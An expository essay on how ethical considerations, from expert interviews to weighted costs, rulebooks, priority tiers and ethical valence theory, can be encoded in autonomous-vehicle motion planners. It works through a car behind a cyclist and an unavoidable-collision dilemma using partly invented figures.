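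The final list has thirteen considerations: rule compliance, social appropriateness, environmental impact, fairness, efficiency, acceptance, cultural adaptation, safety, interaction management, comfort, continuous control, vigilance and readiness, and control transition. Social appropriateness is about whether people near the car find its behaviour considerate, while acceptance is about whether passengers and the public come to trust the technology. Cultural adaptation covers local habits. One expert explained that Dutch cyclists usually keep going until a pedestrian clearly steps into the road, which could seem improper or even immoral in California. Another warned that cars should not copy unsafe local habits, such as the way some people drive at roundabouts.

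The table below shows six of the categories, with the people to whom each reason belongs in brackets.

| Category | Moral | Strategic | Tactical | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule compliance | Follow traffic rules as a duty to society (lawmakers) | – | Behave like a predictable "good driver" (road users) | Warn others of a driver running a red light, and record it (designers) |
| Fairness | Treat people equally and protect the vulnerable (public, road users) | Avoid special lanes that exclude people without automated cars (designers) | Adjust driving to shield vulnerable people (vulnerable road users) | – |
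| Efficiency | – | Respect a passenger's wish to arrive sooner (designers, occupants) | Avoid excessive caution that disrupts traffic (road users) | – |
| Safety | Adapt speed to the traffic if this is safer (designers, public) | Limit speed where people walk (road users) | Leave extra room when the view is blocked (road users) | Detect sudden obstructions early (designers) |
| Comfort | – | Plan for comfort along with safety and efficiency (designers, occupants) | Avoid harsh braking (occupants) | – |
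| Control transition | – | – | – | Warn the driver in good time before handing back control (designers, occupants) |

An empty cell means only that no expert mentioned a consideration that fits there. For example, efficiency has no entry at the moral level, but if a fleet's caution at crosswalks delays its passengers by a total of hundreds of hours a day, the delay plausibly concerns the public as well as each passenger.

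Suryana and colleagues found all thirteen categories within the first 14 interviews, and take this as a sign that the main themes had stabilised. But five of the categories, including environmental impact and acceptance, came from one expert each. A random sample of 18 experts has a 40% chance of missing a consideration that one expert in twenty would raise (0.95^18 ≈ 0.40). The list therefore probably covers common concerns well but misses some unusual ones. Two of the single-expert categories, control transition and vigilance, mainly concern drivers who have to take over from the software, so they apply more to partly automated cars than to autonomous vehicles.

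### What the experts said about the cyclist

After the video, the interviewer asked the experts to predict what all the traffic participants would do next. Experts who thought the car would stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. They said that manufacturers program cars to obey road markings and that pulling out could cause a collision.

Others predicted an overtake, most often because it would save time. Of the six experts whose predictions the article describes, five expected a human driver to take control and pass the cyclist, so they were in effect predicting what people do in partly automated cars. The sixth expected the car itself to pass, because UK law permits overtaking a cyclist riding below 10 mph. The earlier calculations assumed a cyclist riding at 25 km/h (about 16 mph), which would be too fast for that exception.

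Some experts also volunteered an opinion about what the car should do. Only one, the legal specialist, said it should stay behind the bicycle, because developers should continue to program cars to follow traffic rules. At least six said it should overtake, even though this meant crossing the double yellow line. They argued that a car driving slowly behind a bicycle disrupts traffic, frustrates other drivers, increases emissions and makes people less willing to accept the technology. Several added that cyclists find it stressful to have a car close behind them.

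These arguments depend partly on facts missing from the case description. The description includes no traffic behind the car, so the experts who worried about a queue had to assume one. The cyclist's stress is a reason to stop following closely, but the car could also do that by dropping back.

The interviewer then asked the experts to rank the wishes of three people: the passenger, who wants to arrive on time, the cyclist, who wants a safe distance, and the road policymaker, who wants both of them to keep to their lanes for everyone's safety. One expert refused, arguing that legal and safety obligations should decide the matter. The article reports how often each person came first, second and third, and only one combination of rankings fits those totals:

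| Order of priority | Number of experts |
|---|---|
| Cyclist, passenger, policymaker | 7 |
| Cyclist, policymaker, passenger | 5 |
| Policymaker, cyclist, passenger | 5 |

Suryana and colleagues conclude that the experts put vulnerable road users first, wider safety rules second and individual convenience last. That order holds on average, but the most common single ranking put the passenger's punctuality above the policymaker's rule.

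It is also hard to derive a manoeuvre from the rankings. The cyclist would have a safe distance whether the car stayed well back or passed widely in an empty opposite lane. If both options satisfy the cyclist, the choice depends on whether the passenger or the policymaker ranks higher. By that reasoning, seven experts should favour passing and ten should favour staying behind, but the volunteered opinions were at least six to one in favour of passing. Three of those six had ranked the passenger last. They argued mainly from traffic flow, emissions and the cyclist's stress, none of which was among the three wishes they had to rank.

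A later question in the questionnaire was whether the experts preferred staying behind, squeezing past within the lane, or passing in the opposite lane. The article analyses only the answers to earlier questions, so it leaves out the most direct evidence of what these experts wanted.

### Three guidelines, in two versions

From the interviews, Suryana and colleagues derived three guidelines for the cyclist case and possibly for similar ones. In the 2025 preprint, the first is that safety always takes priority. The second is that the car should act pragmatically where strictly obeying the law would inhibit values such as comfort or efficiency, provided that safety is fully maintained. The third is that the car should obey the law by default, with carefully constrained exceptions.

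Suryana and colleagues later published a stricter version in a journal. It requires the car to put the safety of the most vulnerable road users above the interests of better-protected people, such as its own passengers. The car must obey the law unless strict obedience would endanger vulnerable people or harm collective interests, for example by causing discomfort, confusion or indirect risks to other road users. Any departure from the law must fully maintain safety and serve the public good, not just the convenience of the car's occupants.

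The preprint's wording could allow the car to cross an empty lane to save its passenger time, since efficiency was one of the values that justified pragmatic action. Under the journal version, the passenger's meeting alone is not a good enough reason, and the car would need another, such as a long queue behind it.

This is difficult to apply, because a manoeuvre that helps the people in the queue usually helps the passenger too. The tracking condition suggests testing whether the car still crosses the line when the queue is removed and everything else stays the same. If it does, it was probably responding to the passenger's hurry.

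The requirement that safety be "fully maintained" is a bigger problem, because driving in the opposite lane always carries some risk, even if the car can detect a long stretch of clear road. One of the interviewed experts remarked that a car allowed to take no risk might never move. So the guideline needs a threshold for acceptable risk, or a comparison with the risks of staying behind, and the interviews provide neither. Who may authorise a car to break the rule is a separate, legal question.

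### Do the levels hold up?

The classification is least stable where one reason supports several kinds of behaviour. Saving time, for example, can be a strategic or a tactical matter, and Suryana and colleagues think it may sometimes be operational. If developers build a separate component for each level, the navigation program might choose a road because it is fast, and the planner might then penalise every second of delay on it, without anyone having decided how much the passenger's time should count in total.

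Rule compliance spans three levels, from the duty to obey the law to the recording of other drivers' offences, so a developer can't assign the law only to a moral component. For example, the software that chooses manoeuvres must account for a double yellow line, and the controller must keep the wheels on the correct side of it.

The category names can also hide disagreement. One expert cited safety as a reason to stay behind the cyclist, because overtaking is risky, and another cited it as a reason to overtake, because a slow car disrupts traffic. An instruction to prioritise safety would not settle whether to overtake. To make it usable, a developer would have to estimate separately the risk of meeting an oncoming car, the risk to the cyclist from a car close behind, and the risk of a rear-end collision in the queue.

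The researchers' own coding shows how hard it is to assign reasons to levels. They measured agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed proportion of agreement and *p*ₑ is the proportion expected by chance. Kappa was 0.77 for the moral level and 0.62 for the tactical level, for the pairs of coders that the article gives as examples. It was only 0.11 to 0.22 for the strategic level and 0.00 to 0.18 for the operational level. The coders then discussed their differences until they agreed on everything, but this doesn't show that another team would reach the same result.

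Low kappa values can be misleading when a label is rare. If two coders each label three of 50 statements operational but choose different ones, they agree on 44 of the 50, yet kappa is slightly below zero. Still, they have not agreed on any operational statement. The figures give some support to the distinction between moral and other reasons, which matters most for separating ethics from engineering. They give much less support to dividing the other reasons into three levels.

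### From expert opinion to what a car ought to do

The interviews are most useful for discovering considerations. If one expert points out that a car following closely makes cyclists nervous, a developer can check whether this is true and add it to the list if it is, even if no other expert mentioned it. Suryana and colleagues have also used people's reasons in a formula for scoring trajectories, but the formula does not yet include the priority order from the interviews.

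Priorities are harder to justify in this way. Twelve of the 17 experts who gave a ranking put the cyclist first. If they had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such experts who would do the same would be about 44% to 90%. They were not, so even this range is too narrow, and a precise figure would still only describe what experts think.

*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that a system under meaningful human control must track normative reasons, meaning considerations that actually count in favour of an action, and that tracking the wrong kind of reasons is morally problematic. Suryana and colleagues use the same definition, but an interview can only record what someone believes to be a good reason. Most of these experts know a great deal about sensors, planning or human behaviour, so they are good judges of whether following a cyclist disrupts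 traffic, but this knowledge gives them no special authority on how much disruption justifies breaking the law.

One person's general principles can also conflict with their verdicts on cases. Four experts described following traffic rules as a moral baseline when they answered the opening questions, but two of them later said that the car should cross the double yellow line. They may have had exceptions in mind all along, or the video may have changed their minds. A developer who had asked only the general question would have programmed the car differently from one who had asked only about the cyclist.

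The choice of participants also matters. The only lawyer was also the only person who said the car should stay behind. Six lawyers and one engineer might have produced the opposite majority. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that their results reflect mainly Western views, and suggest that future studies include regulators, insurers and urban planners. They asked the experts to rank the wishes of cyclists, passengers and policymakers, but did not include separate groups of any of the three.

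## Writing considerations as limits, costs or ranked rules

Before a planner can put a cyclist's safety first, someone has to express safety as a number that the software can calculate for each candidate trajectory. They also have to do this for legal compliance and the passenger's time, then decide how the planner combines the numbers. Different ways of combining the same numbers can lead to different manoeuvres.

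The figures in this example are invented. The car behind the cyclist can stay there, pass wide by crossing the double yellow line, or pass close within its own lane. Each manoeuvre has scores for risk, time over the line and delay. The risk units are arbitrary and serve only for comparison.

| Manoeuvre | Risk | Seconds over the line | Seconds of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1 | 0 | 60 |
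| Pass wide | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Pass close | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Staying behind is safest but takes a minute longer. Passing wide is almost as safe but breaks the law for five seconds. Passing close avoids the delay and keeps to the correct side of the line, but it is by far the most dangerous.

### Weighted sums

Weights are the most common way to set priorities in motion planning, according to *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026). The planner picks the manoeuvre with the lowest weighted total. Suppose the weights are 1 per unit of risk, 2 per second over the line and 0.25 per second of delay. The last column shows the result of tripling the weight on risk.

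| Manoeuvre | Total with a risk weight of 1 | Total with a risk weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1 + 0 + 15 = 16 | 3 + 0 + 15 = 18 |
| Pass wide | 2 + 10 + 0 = 12 | 6 + 10 + 0 = 16 |
| Pass close | 8 + 0 + 0 = 8 | 24 + 0 + 0 = 24 |

The car squeezes past the cyclist with the first set of weights and crosses the line with the second. If the risk weight rises above 5, the car stays behind the cyclist. An engineer could therefore get any of the three manoeuvres by changing one number.

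Weights determine how much of one consideration the car will trade for another. In the first set, one unit of risk counts as much as four seconds of delay, so the car accepts seven extra units of risk to save a minute. An engineer who sets the risk weight while tuning the car's behaviour near obstacles, and the delay weight while tuning its progress, may never notice that together they set this trade-off. Even a heavy weight on risk doesn't guarantee it priority, because enough delay can outweigh any given amount of risk. With a risk weight of 10, the car stays behind if this adds 60 seconds of delay, but it crosses the line if staying behind would add more than 80.

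Halder and colleagues also note that good weights depend heavily on the traffic situation, that people easily misinterpret them, and that scores in different units often need rescaling before it makes sense to add them. A weighted sum also can't select some reasonable compromises. Suppose the car could wait 30 seconds and then pass within its lane where the road is slightly wider, for a risk of 5. This is safer than passing close at once and quicker than staying behind. The planner would prefer it to staying behind only if a unit of risk counted for less than 7.5 seconds of delay, and to the immediate close pass only if a unit of risk counted for more than 10 seconds. No weights satisfy both conditions, so the planner would never choose the compromise.

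Some designs assign weights to the people a manoeuvre affects, and others add terms for sharing risk fairly among them. Both approaches change what the planner adds up, but any design that relies on a weighted sum still has to set how much of one consideration offsets a given amount of another.

### Limits that no gain can outweigh

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, connect the mathematics of control to moral theory. Minimising a cost function resembles consequentialism, because in both the right action is the one with the best overall result. A constraint resembles a deontological duty, because no amount of comfort or saved time can justify breaking it.

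They start with a simple cost function for steering:

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the car's distance from its desired path at moment i, δ(j) is the steering angle at moment j, and C₁ and C₂ are weights. A higher C₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car stray further from the path. Engineers could add a term for hitting a pedestrian and give it a very large weight, but Gerdes and Thornton prefer to make collision avoidance a constraint. Extremely unequal weights can disrupt the calculation and cause rapidly changing steering or extreme manoeuvres. The trade-off in the formula also obscures how clearly avoiding a pedestrian matters more than steering smoothly.

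Gerdes and Thornton write the constraint in terms of collisions instead of injuries because a car's sensors give it too little information to predict injuries reliably. In order of priority, their rules forbid hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, another vehicle, and any other object. To apply them, the car only has to classify what is in front of it. Gerdes and Thornton accept that this will sometimes give a worse result, since a minor injury to a pedestrian could cost society less than extensive property damage. They think people might accept such results in exchange for clear rules that put human life first.

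Weights still matter for everything below these limits, and Gerdes and Thornton use virtue ethics to help set them. An automated taxi might give more weight to its passengers' comfort, as a good chauffeur would, while an automated ambulance might leave more room around pedestrians.

Gerdes and Thornton suggest treating traffic laws as costs rather than constraints, because human drivers do. People roll through stop signs, exceed speed limits by a few miles per hour and cross double yellow lines to get round double-parked vehicles. In one of their simulations, an obstacle blocks the car's lane on a two-lane road with a shoulder. If the lane boundaries are hard limits, the car stops and stays there, lengthening the blockage for everyone behind. If crossing the centre line has a low cost, the car passes on the left when there is no oncoming traffic. When the car's view ahead is too short for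 it to pass safely, Gerdes and Thornton would keep that cost high and perhaps let the car use the shoulder.

They developed the approach further with Selina Pan and Stephen Erlien in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (2017). Thornton's doctoral dissertation, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), reports experiments with an autonomous vehicle on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line. The experiments show how different design choices affect a steering controller that has to balance path tracking, obstacle avoidance and traffic law.

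By 2023 Gerdes had become stricter about the law. In *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, a car may break a traffic law only if it needs to do so to avoid a collision, so it could not cross the line just to save the passenger a minute.

A strict limit on one consideration can worsen another. Suppose the engineers forbid crossing the double line but leave risk as a cost with a weight of 1. That rules out the wide pass, so the planner compares staying behind, at a cost of 16, with passing close, at 8. It picks the close pass, which is the most dangerous manoeuvre. A constraint against collisions would not prevent this, because a close pass that goes as planned involves no contact. The engineers would also need to set a minimum gap between the car and the cyclist, or give risk a much higher weight.

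### When no trajectory satisfies every limit

Adding limits creates the opposite problem, because they can rule out every manoeuvre when the car still has to do something. If the engineers cap risk at 3 and delay at 30 seconds and forbid any time over the line, the planner would discard all three manoeuvres. Staying behind takes too long, passing wide crosses the line and passing close is too risky.

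*Coordinated Control Design for Ethical Maneuvering of Autonomous Vehicles* (Németh, 2023) has the car brake as hard as it can without changing direction. The car may still hit someone, but its behaviour is predictable, which gives other people a chance to protect themselves. The paper also forbids driving on the pavement, even if it is empty and using it might prevent a collision, on the grounds that a car with uncertain measurements can't take responsibility for breaking the rules. This approach avoids relying on the car's judgement in an emergency, but it allows some collisions that the car could have avoided.

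Gerdes and Thornton use soft constraints instead. A soft constraint allows a violation but adds a large penalty for it. For the double line, the planner would have to satisfy

seconds over the line ≤ s, with s ≥ 0,

and would add ρ × s to the cost, where s is called a slack variable and ρ is the penalty. There is then always some solution, and larger penalties protect the more important limits. The price is that broken limits go back into a weighted sum.

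Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, built a planner of this kind at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. It sorts nine families of driving rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. The penalty is

Σⱼ ρⱼ Σₖ (sₖ⁽ʲ⁾)²,

where sₖ⁽ʲ⁾ is the violation in tier j at time step k, and each tier's weight ρⱼ is far larger than the next one's. Only the physical bounds on acceleration, steering and speed are hard. Even collision avoidance is soft. Hajieghrary and colleagues say openly that a large enough benefit in a lower tier can outweigh a violation in a higher one.

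Squaring the violations also makes the penalty for small ones very small, since a violation of 0.1 adds only 0.01 before weighting. With a large enough weight, a penalty proportional to the violation would enforce each tier exactly whenever that was possible. Hajieghrary and colleagues chose squares because they made the solver more reliable. The planner also uses one slack variable for a whole tier at each time step, which keeps the calculation small but means that once the car breaks one rule by a given amount, it can break others in the same tier by up to that amount without extra penalty.

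In return, the method is fast enough to replan ten times a second, with a median solving time of 28 milliseconds and a maximum of 104. It also records how far the car breaks each rule, so an engineer can later review the trade-offs. In simulations of 150 recorded traffic scenarios, its average compliance with 16 safety and regulatory rules was within 0.04 percentage points of the recorded human driving. But compliance was 2.9 points lower for staying off surfaces unfit for driving and 2.3 points lower for the speed limit, mainly in scenarios where the planner's path diverged most from the human driver's.

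Sorting the rules into tiers is partly a moral decision. This planner puts following distance in the lowest tier, below comfort, although a separate collision rule in the top tier sets a minimum distance. Behind a cyclist, it would shorten the gap rather than brake uncomfortably hard, until the collision rule took effect. Someone concerned about the cyclist's unease might rank following distance much higher.

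### Rulebooks

Engineers can also rank the rules without giving them weights. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, developed a general way to do this in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). They define a rule as a function that gives each possible outcome a number, which is zero for full compliance and higher for worse violations. An outcome includes the movements of the car and everyone else in the scene.

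They prefer to score how badly a rule is broken, not just whether it is broken. For a 45 km/h speed limit, the score could be the time the car spends above 45, perhaps multiplied by its largest excess. For collisions with people, it could be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. When the car can't avoid a violation, it can then choose the lesser one, so the problem is never infeasible.

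A rulebook is a set of these rules together with a pre-order, a ranking where two rules may be equal, or incomparable because nobody has specified how they relate. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranking rule that *x* violates less.

Suppose risk outranks both the line and delay, which are incomparable with each other. Staying behind causes more delay than passing wide, but it is less risky. It is also less risky than passing close. The rulebook therefore selects staying behind, even though nobody has decided whether the line matters more than delay.

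If the rules form a single ranking with no ties or gaps, they produce a lexicographic order, like that of words in a dictionary. The planner compares the manoeuvres on the first rule, uses the second only to break ties, and so on. The three invented manoeuvres rank as follows.

| First | Second | Third | Manoeuvre chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Line | Delay | Stay behind |
| Risk | Delay | Line | Stay behind |
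| Line | Risk | Delay | Stay behind |
| Line | Delay | Risk | Pass close |
| Delay | Risk | Line | Pass wide |
| Delay | Line | Risk | Pass close |

When risk comes first, the comparison between 1, 2 and 8 settles the matter, and the other two scores have no effect.

Suryana and colleagues collected 17 rankings from experts. All of them match one of the first three rows if the cyclist's wish stands for low risk, the policymaker's for keeping to the lane and the passenger's for avoiding delay. Applied as strict orders, these rankings would keep the car behind the bicycle, although most of the experts who volunteered an opinion wanted it to pass. The experts probably did not mean that the slightest reduction in risk should outweigh any delay.

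*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treat weighted sums as the special case in which all rules are equal. But making the rules equal doesn't determine their weights. By the definition above, if risk, line and delay are equal, one manoeuvre beats another only if it is no worse on any score and better on at least one. None of the three manoeuvres meets this condition against another, so they remain unranked. Censi and colleagues allow developers to merge equal rules by adding their scores with any positive weights, but developers who do this must again choose an exchange rate.

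Gaps in a ranking also leave decisions to developers. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car meets an obstacle and can stop, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lane boundary on a shorter or a longer path. Avoiding a blockage ranks highest and keeping the path short ranks lowest. Lane keeping and clearance from the obstacle rank between them but are not ranked against each other. This rulebook rules out stopping and places the shorter crossing above the longer one, but it doesn't determine whether the car should squeeze past or cross. If developers rank lane keeping above clearance, the car squeezes past. If they rank clearance higher, it takes the shorter crossing.

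Censi and colleagues see such gaps as freedom to settle details that nobody cares about. They suggest that national regulations should ideally set the main priorities and developers should fill in the rest. They prove that adding a priority in this way never reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. But if the obstacle is a cyclist, choosing between squeezing past and crossing the line is a moral decision, and a regulator that left this gap would be leaving that decision to the developer.

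### Relaxing the lowest rules first

A rulebook ranks trajectories but doesn't generate them. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) turns a ranking into steering and acceleration commands. It groups rules of equal priority into classes and puts the classes in a single order. The planner first looks for a trajectory that satisfies every rule. If there is none, it relaxes the lowest class and minimises the violation, while still enforcing the others. If that fails, it relaxes only the second-lowest class, then the lowest two together, then only the third-lowest, and so on until it finds a trajectory. This is a form of minimum-violation planning, which looks for the trajectory that breaks the rules least, given their priorities.

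The invented example limits risk to 3, time over the line to zero and delay to 30 seconds. No manoeuvre meets all three limits. If delay has the lowest priority, the planner relaxes that limit first and the car stays behind, whereas if the line has the lowest priority, the car passes wide. Risk ranks first in both cases. A strict comparison of risk scores would always choose staying behind, which scores 1, over passing wide, which scores 2. Here both scores are within the limit, so the planner treats them as equally acceptable.

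Xiao and colleagues simulated three scenarios with eight rules, scoring violations from 0 to 1. In the first, the autonomous car could not keep the required distance from both a moving car and a parked car at normal speed, because the required distance grows with speed. The planner relaxed the minimum-speed rule, which ranked lowest, and satisfied the other seven. The violation score was 0.539.

The third scenario is closer to the cyclist case. Somebody had just got out of a parked car in front of the autonomous vehicle. The planner again relaxed only the minimum speed, so the vehicle stopped behind the parked car. This was correct under the ranking, but Xiao and colleagues thought it might be undesirable, so they also relaxed lane keeping and comfort. The vehicle then went round the parked car, with violations of 0.058 for lane keeping and 0.359 for minimum speed. They had in effect overruled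 their own ranking by hand, since it placed lane keeping above minimum speed and therefore made this trajectory worse than stopping.

In Censi and colleagues' obstacle example, avoiding a blockage ranked above lane keeping, and the car never stopped if it could get past. The two groups put progress at opposite ends of their rankings in similar scenes. Neither ranking seems right for every road, since it is pointless to wait indefinitely behind a parked car and reckless to put progress above everything else on a blind bend.

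The number of combinations to try can also become large, since *n* classes give 2ⁿ combinations. Three classes give 8, and ten give 1,024. Xiao and colleagues note that running the calculations in parallel would help. A developer can also merge classes, but this removes distinctions that may be there for good reason.

### Large gains at the bottom of a ranking

A strict order doesn't account for how much the car could gain on the lower rules. In the invented example, if passing wide had a risk of 1.01 instead of 2 and staying behind added an hour to the trip, a strict order with risk first would still keep the car behind the cyclist. Xiao and colleagues' second scenario is a milder case. One trajectory kept to the lane but violated the minimum-speed rule by 0.646. Another reduced that violation to 0.111 but violated lane keeping by 0.124. The ranking puts the slower trajectory first, however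 small the other's intrusion into the next lane.

The effect is more troubling for collisions. Censi and colleagues describe a rulebook in which avoiding collisions that are the car's fault ranks above avoiding collisions that other people cause. The car then hits an obstacle in its own lane rather than swerving into an oncoming vehicle, which may well be right. But under a strict order, it would also choose a severe crash caused by someone else over a minor one that was its own fault.

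One remedy is to ignore small differences in the higher scores, as the risk limit of 3 did above. Halder and colleagues also use rounding to make strict orders easier to compute. The usual method solves a separate problem for each rule while holding the results for higher rules fixed, so the work grows with the number of rules. In general, no set of weights can replace this method exactly, because a long delay can outweigh a small enough reduction in risk, however heavily risk is weighted. Rounding sets a smallest step, so the scores can be combined into a single number without changing their order of priority.

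Halder and colleagues do this with binary digits, but decimal digits show the idea. Count risk in steps of four units, delay in steps of ten seconds and time over the line in whole seconds, always rounding down. With the order risk, delay, line, the first digit stands for risk, the second for delay and the third for the line:

| Manoeuvre | Risk step | Delay step | Line step | Combined number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
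| Stay behind | 0 | 6 | 0 | 060 |
| Pass wide | 0 | 0 | 5 | 005 |
| Pass close | 2 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

The lowest number is 005, so the car passes wide. If the engineers count risk in steps of one unit instead, the numbers become 160, 205 and 800, and the car stays behind.

Because the step size can change the manoeuvre, it needs as much justification as a weight would. A step or limit could supply the risk threshold missing from Suryana and colleagues' guidelines, but somebody would have to justify the figure. Rounding also creates arbitrary boundaries. With steps of four, risks of 0.1 and 3.9 count as equal, while 3.9 and 4.1 do not, so a tiny error in estimating risk could change whether the car passes. Smaller steps reduce the differences that rounding ignores, but they bring the planner closer to a strict order, in which trivial differences in risk determine the manoeuvre.

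## Scoring a manoeuvre by the interests of the people it affects

Some designs start from the people a manoeuvre affects, rather than from a ranking of considerations such as risk, delay and keeping to the lane, as a rulebook does. The software estimates how good or bad each candidate manoeuvre would be for each person, then combines the estimates. Researchers have worked out this approach in detail for unavoidable collisions and for a car stuck behind a cyclist.

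### Claims and valences

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes ethical valence theory, in which everyone on the road, including the car's passengers, has a claim on how the car behaves. A person's claim to safety is stronger the more badly a collision would injure them. The car should satisfy as many claims as it can, and if they conflict, it needs a rule for choosing between them.

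To measure the strength of a claim, the software estimates harm as

h = c × |v₂ − v₁|,

where v₁ and v₂ are the person's velocities before and after the collision, and c is a vulnerability factor that rises with the probability of serious injury. The car may also fail to carry out a manoeuvre exactly. In the example below, it usually has an 80% chance of doing what it planned and a 10% chance of ending up in each neighbouring manoeuvre. Weighting the harms by these probabilities gives the expected harm.

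Each person also has a valence, a rank that represents how acceptable society finds it to favour them. The paper's sample ranking, which draws on the Moral Machine results, puts young pedestrians first, then old pedestrians, young passengers, old passengers, adult pedestrians and adult passengers. Evans and colleagues offer it only as an illustration, and note that a German government ethics commission has ruled out distinctions by personal features such as age and gender. Under that restriction, a valence could do little more than distinguish between types of road user, such as cyclists and pedestrians.

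They also point out that one fact can affect both quantities. Old people are more likely to die in a collision, which strengthens their claim, and a society may also give them a higher or lower valence. Designers who don't separate the two could count age twice. A valence can also change how people behave. If cars protected motorcyclists without helmets because they are easier to injure, riders would have less reason to wear one.

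A moral profile is the rule that combines claims and valences. Evans and colleagues describe two. *Risk-averse altruism* protects the person with the highest valence as long as the risk to the car's passengers is not severe. *Threshold egoism* protects the passengers as long as the risk to anyone with a higher valence is not severe. "Severe" typically means a 10% probability of serious injury. The thresholds for severe risk are a change in velocity of 7.78 metres per second (28 km/h) for people in a frontal car crash and 6.94 metres per second (25 km/h) for a pedestrian.

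### The same dilemma at two speeds

In the worked example, an autonomous vehicle with one young and two adult passengers can hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence and the autonomous vehicle's passengers have the lowest. The expected harms at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) are as follows.

| Manoeuvre | Harm to the vehicle's passengers | Harm to people in the other car | Harm to the pedestrian |
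|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the other car | 7.02 | 15.12 | 1.57 |
| Hit the pedestrian | 2.46 | 1.68 | 12.57 |
| Hit the wall | 12.64 | 0 | 1.57 |

Under the altruistic profile, the vehicle hits the pedestrian. Hitting the wall or the other car would put the passengers at severe risk, so the profile's exception applies and the vehicle minimises harm to them instead. Under the egoistic profile, the vehicle hits the wall, because either alternative would put someone with a higher valence at severe risk.

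At 7.5 metres per second (27 km/h), the choices swap. With the altruistic profile, the car hits the wall to spare the pedestrian, because the impact no longer puts the passengers at severe risk. With the egoistic profile, it hits the pedestrian to spare the passengers, because that collision is no longer severe either.

A buyer who chose a profile by its name might therefore get the opposite of what they expected in the crashes that matter most. Each profile protects one side completely until the risk to the other side passes the threshold for severe, and then it switches. If the car would hit either the wall or the pedestrian at the same speed, both profiles choose the wall when that speed is between 25 and 28 km/h, because such an impact is severe for a pedestrian but not for a passenger.

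The harm formula gives nearly the same score to a pedestrian and someone inside a car. At the higher speed, being hit scores 15.71 for the pedestrian and hitting the wall scores 15.80 for the passengers, before the probabilities are applied. Almost all the extra protection for the pedestrian comes from the valence and the lower threshold. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the vulnerability factor is only an approximation, because public crash databases lack the impact speeds needed for a better one.

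### From ranks to weights

The 2020 version applies only when every available action would endanger someone or break a traffic rule, and leaves all other driving to the ordinary planner. Like Millan-Blanquel and colleagues' software, it would therefore do nothing when the car is behind the cyclist. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) extended it to normal driving by turning valences into numerical weights. The planner already penalises getting close to other people, and the extended version multiplies this penalty by each person's weight. If the cyclist's claim is stronger than the passengers', the penalty for approaching the bicycle is larger, so the car slows down or leaves more room.

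The later version offers three ways to combine the harms of an unavoidable collision. A contractarian rule, based on John Rawls's theory of justice, keeps the car within traffic law, protects people who had no part in the situation, and then minimises the largest expected harm while keeping everyone else's below a danger threshold. A utilitarian rule minimises the weighted sum of expected harms. An egalitarian rule also multiplies each harm by a measure of how unevenly it falls.

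Under the utilitarian rule with equal weights, hitting the wall has the lowest total in the table above, at 14.21, compared with 16.71 for hitting the pedestrian. But these totals count each vehicle as one road user. If the software counts the three people in the autonomous vehicle and the two in the other car separately, the total rises to 39.49 for hitting the wall and 23.31 for hitting the pedestrian, so the autonomous vehicle hits the pedestrian. A programmer could determine this outcome without noticing, by deciding whether the sum counts vehicles or people. The 2020 version was intended to avoid adding up different people's claims.

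Evans and colleagues suggest setting the weights by collecting standard cases, agreeing on the right result in each, and looking for weights that produce those results. This is workable, but people have to agree about the cases before the formula can help them.

### A score for each person at each moment

In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) developed a score for everyday conflicts. The score is meant to show how far a trajectory satisfies the tracking condition.

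They start by choosing the people and giving each of them one or more reasons. Their example has the same three roles as the expert interviews. The policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, the cyclist wants safety and comfort, and the passenger, whom they call the driver, wants to save time. For each reason, a function gives the trajectory a score between 0 and 1 at every moment, where 1 means that the person is fully satisfied. The software averages these scores over the whole trajectory, multiplies each average by weights, and adds up the results:

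S(T) = B × Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ(T).

Fᵢⱼ(T) is the average score of trajectory T for person i's reason j, αᵢⱼ is the importance of that reason to that person, and wᵢ is the person's weight. The people's weights add up to 1, as do the weights of each person's reasons. B is a balance factor supposed to discourage ignoring anyone. Since each person in the example has only one reason, the α weights are all 1.

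The functions all have the same shape. They stay at 1 up to a threshold and then fall exponentially:

- The policymaker's score is 1 while the car is on its own side of the road, and e^(−0.2x) when it is x metres over the centre line.
- The driver's score is 1 until the car has spent too long close to the cyclist. It is then e^(−0.2t), where t is the number of seconds past the limit.
- The cyclist's score is the product of a safety score and a comfort score. Safety is e^(−0.2y) when the car is y metres inside the distance that feels safe. Comfort is e^(−0.2u) when the car has been that close for u seconds longer than the cyclist tolerates.

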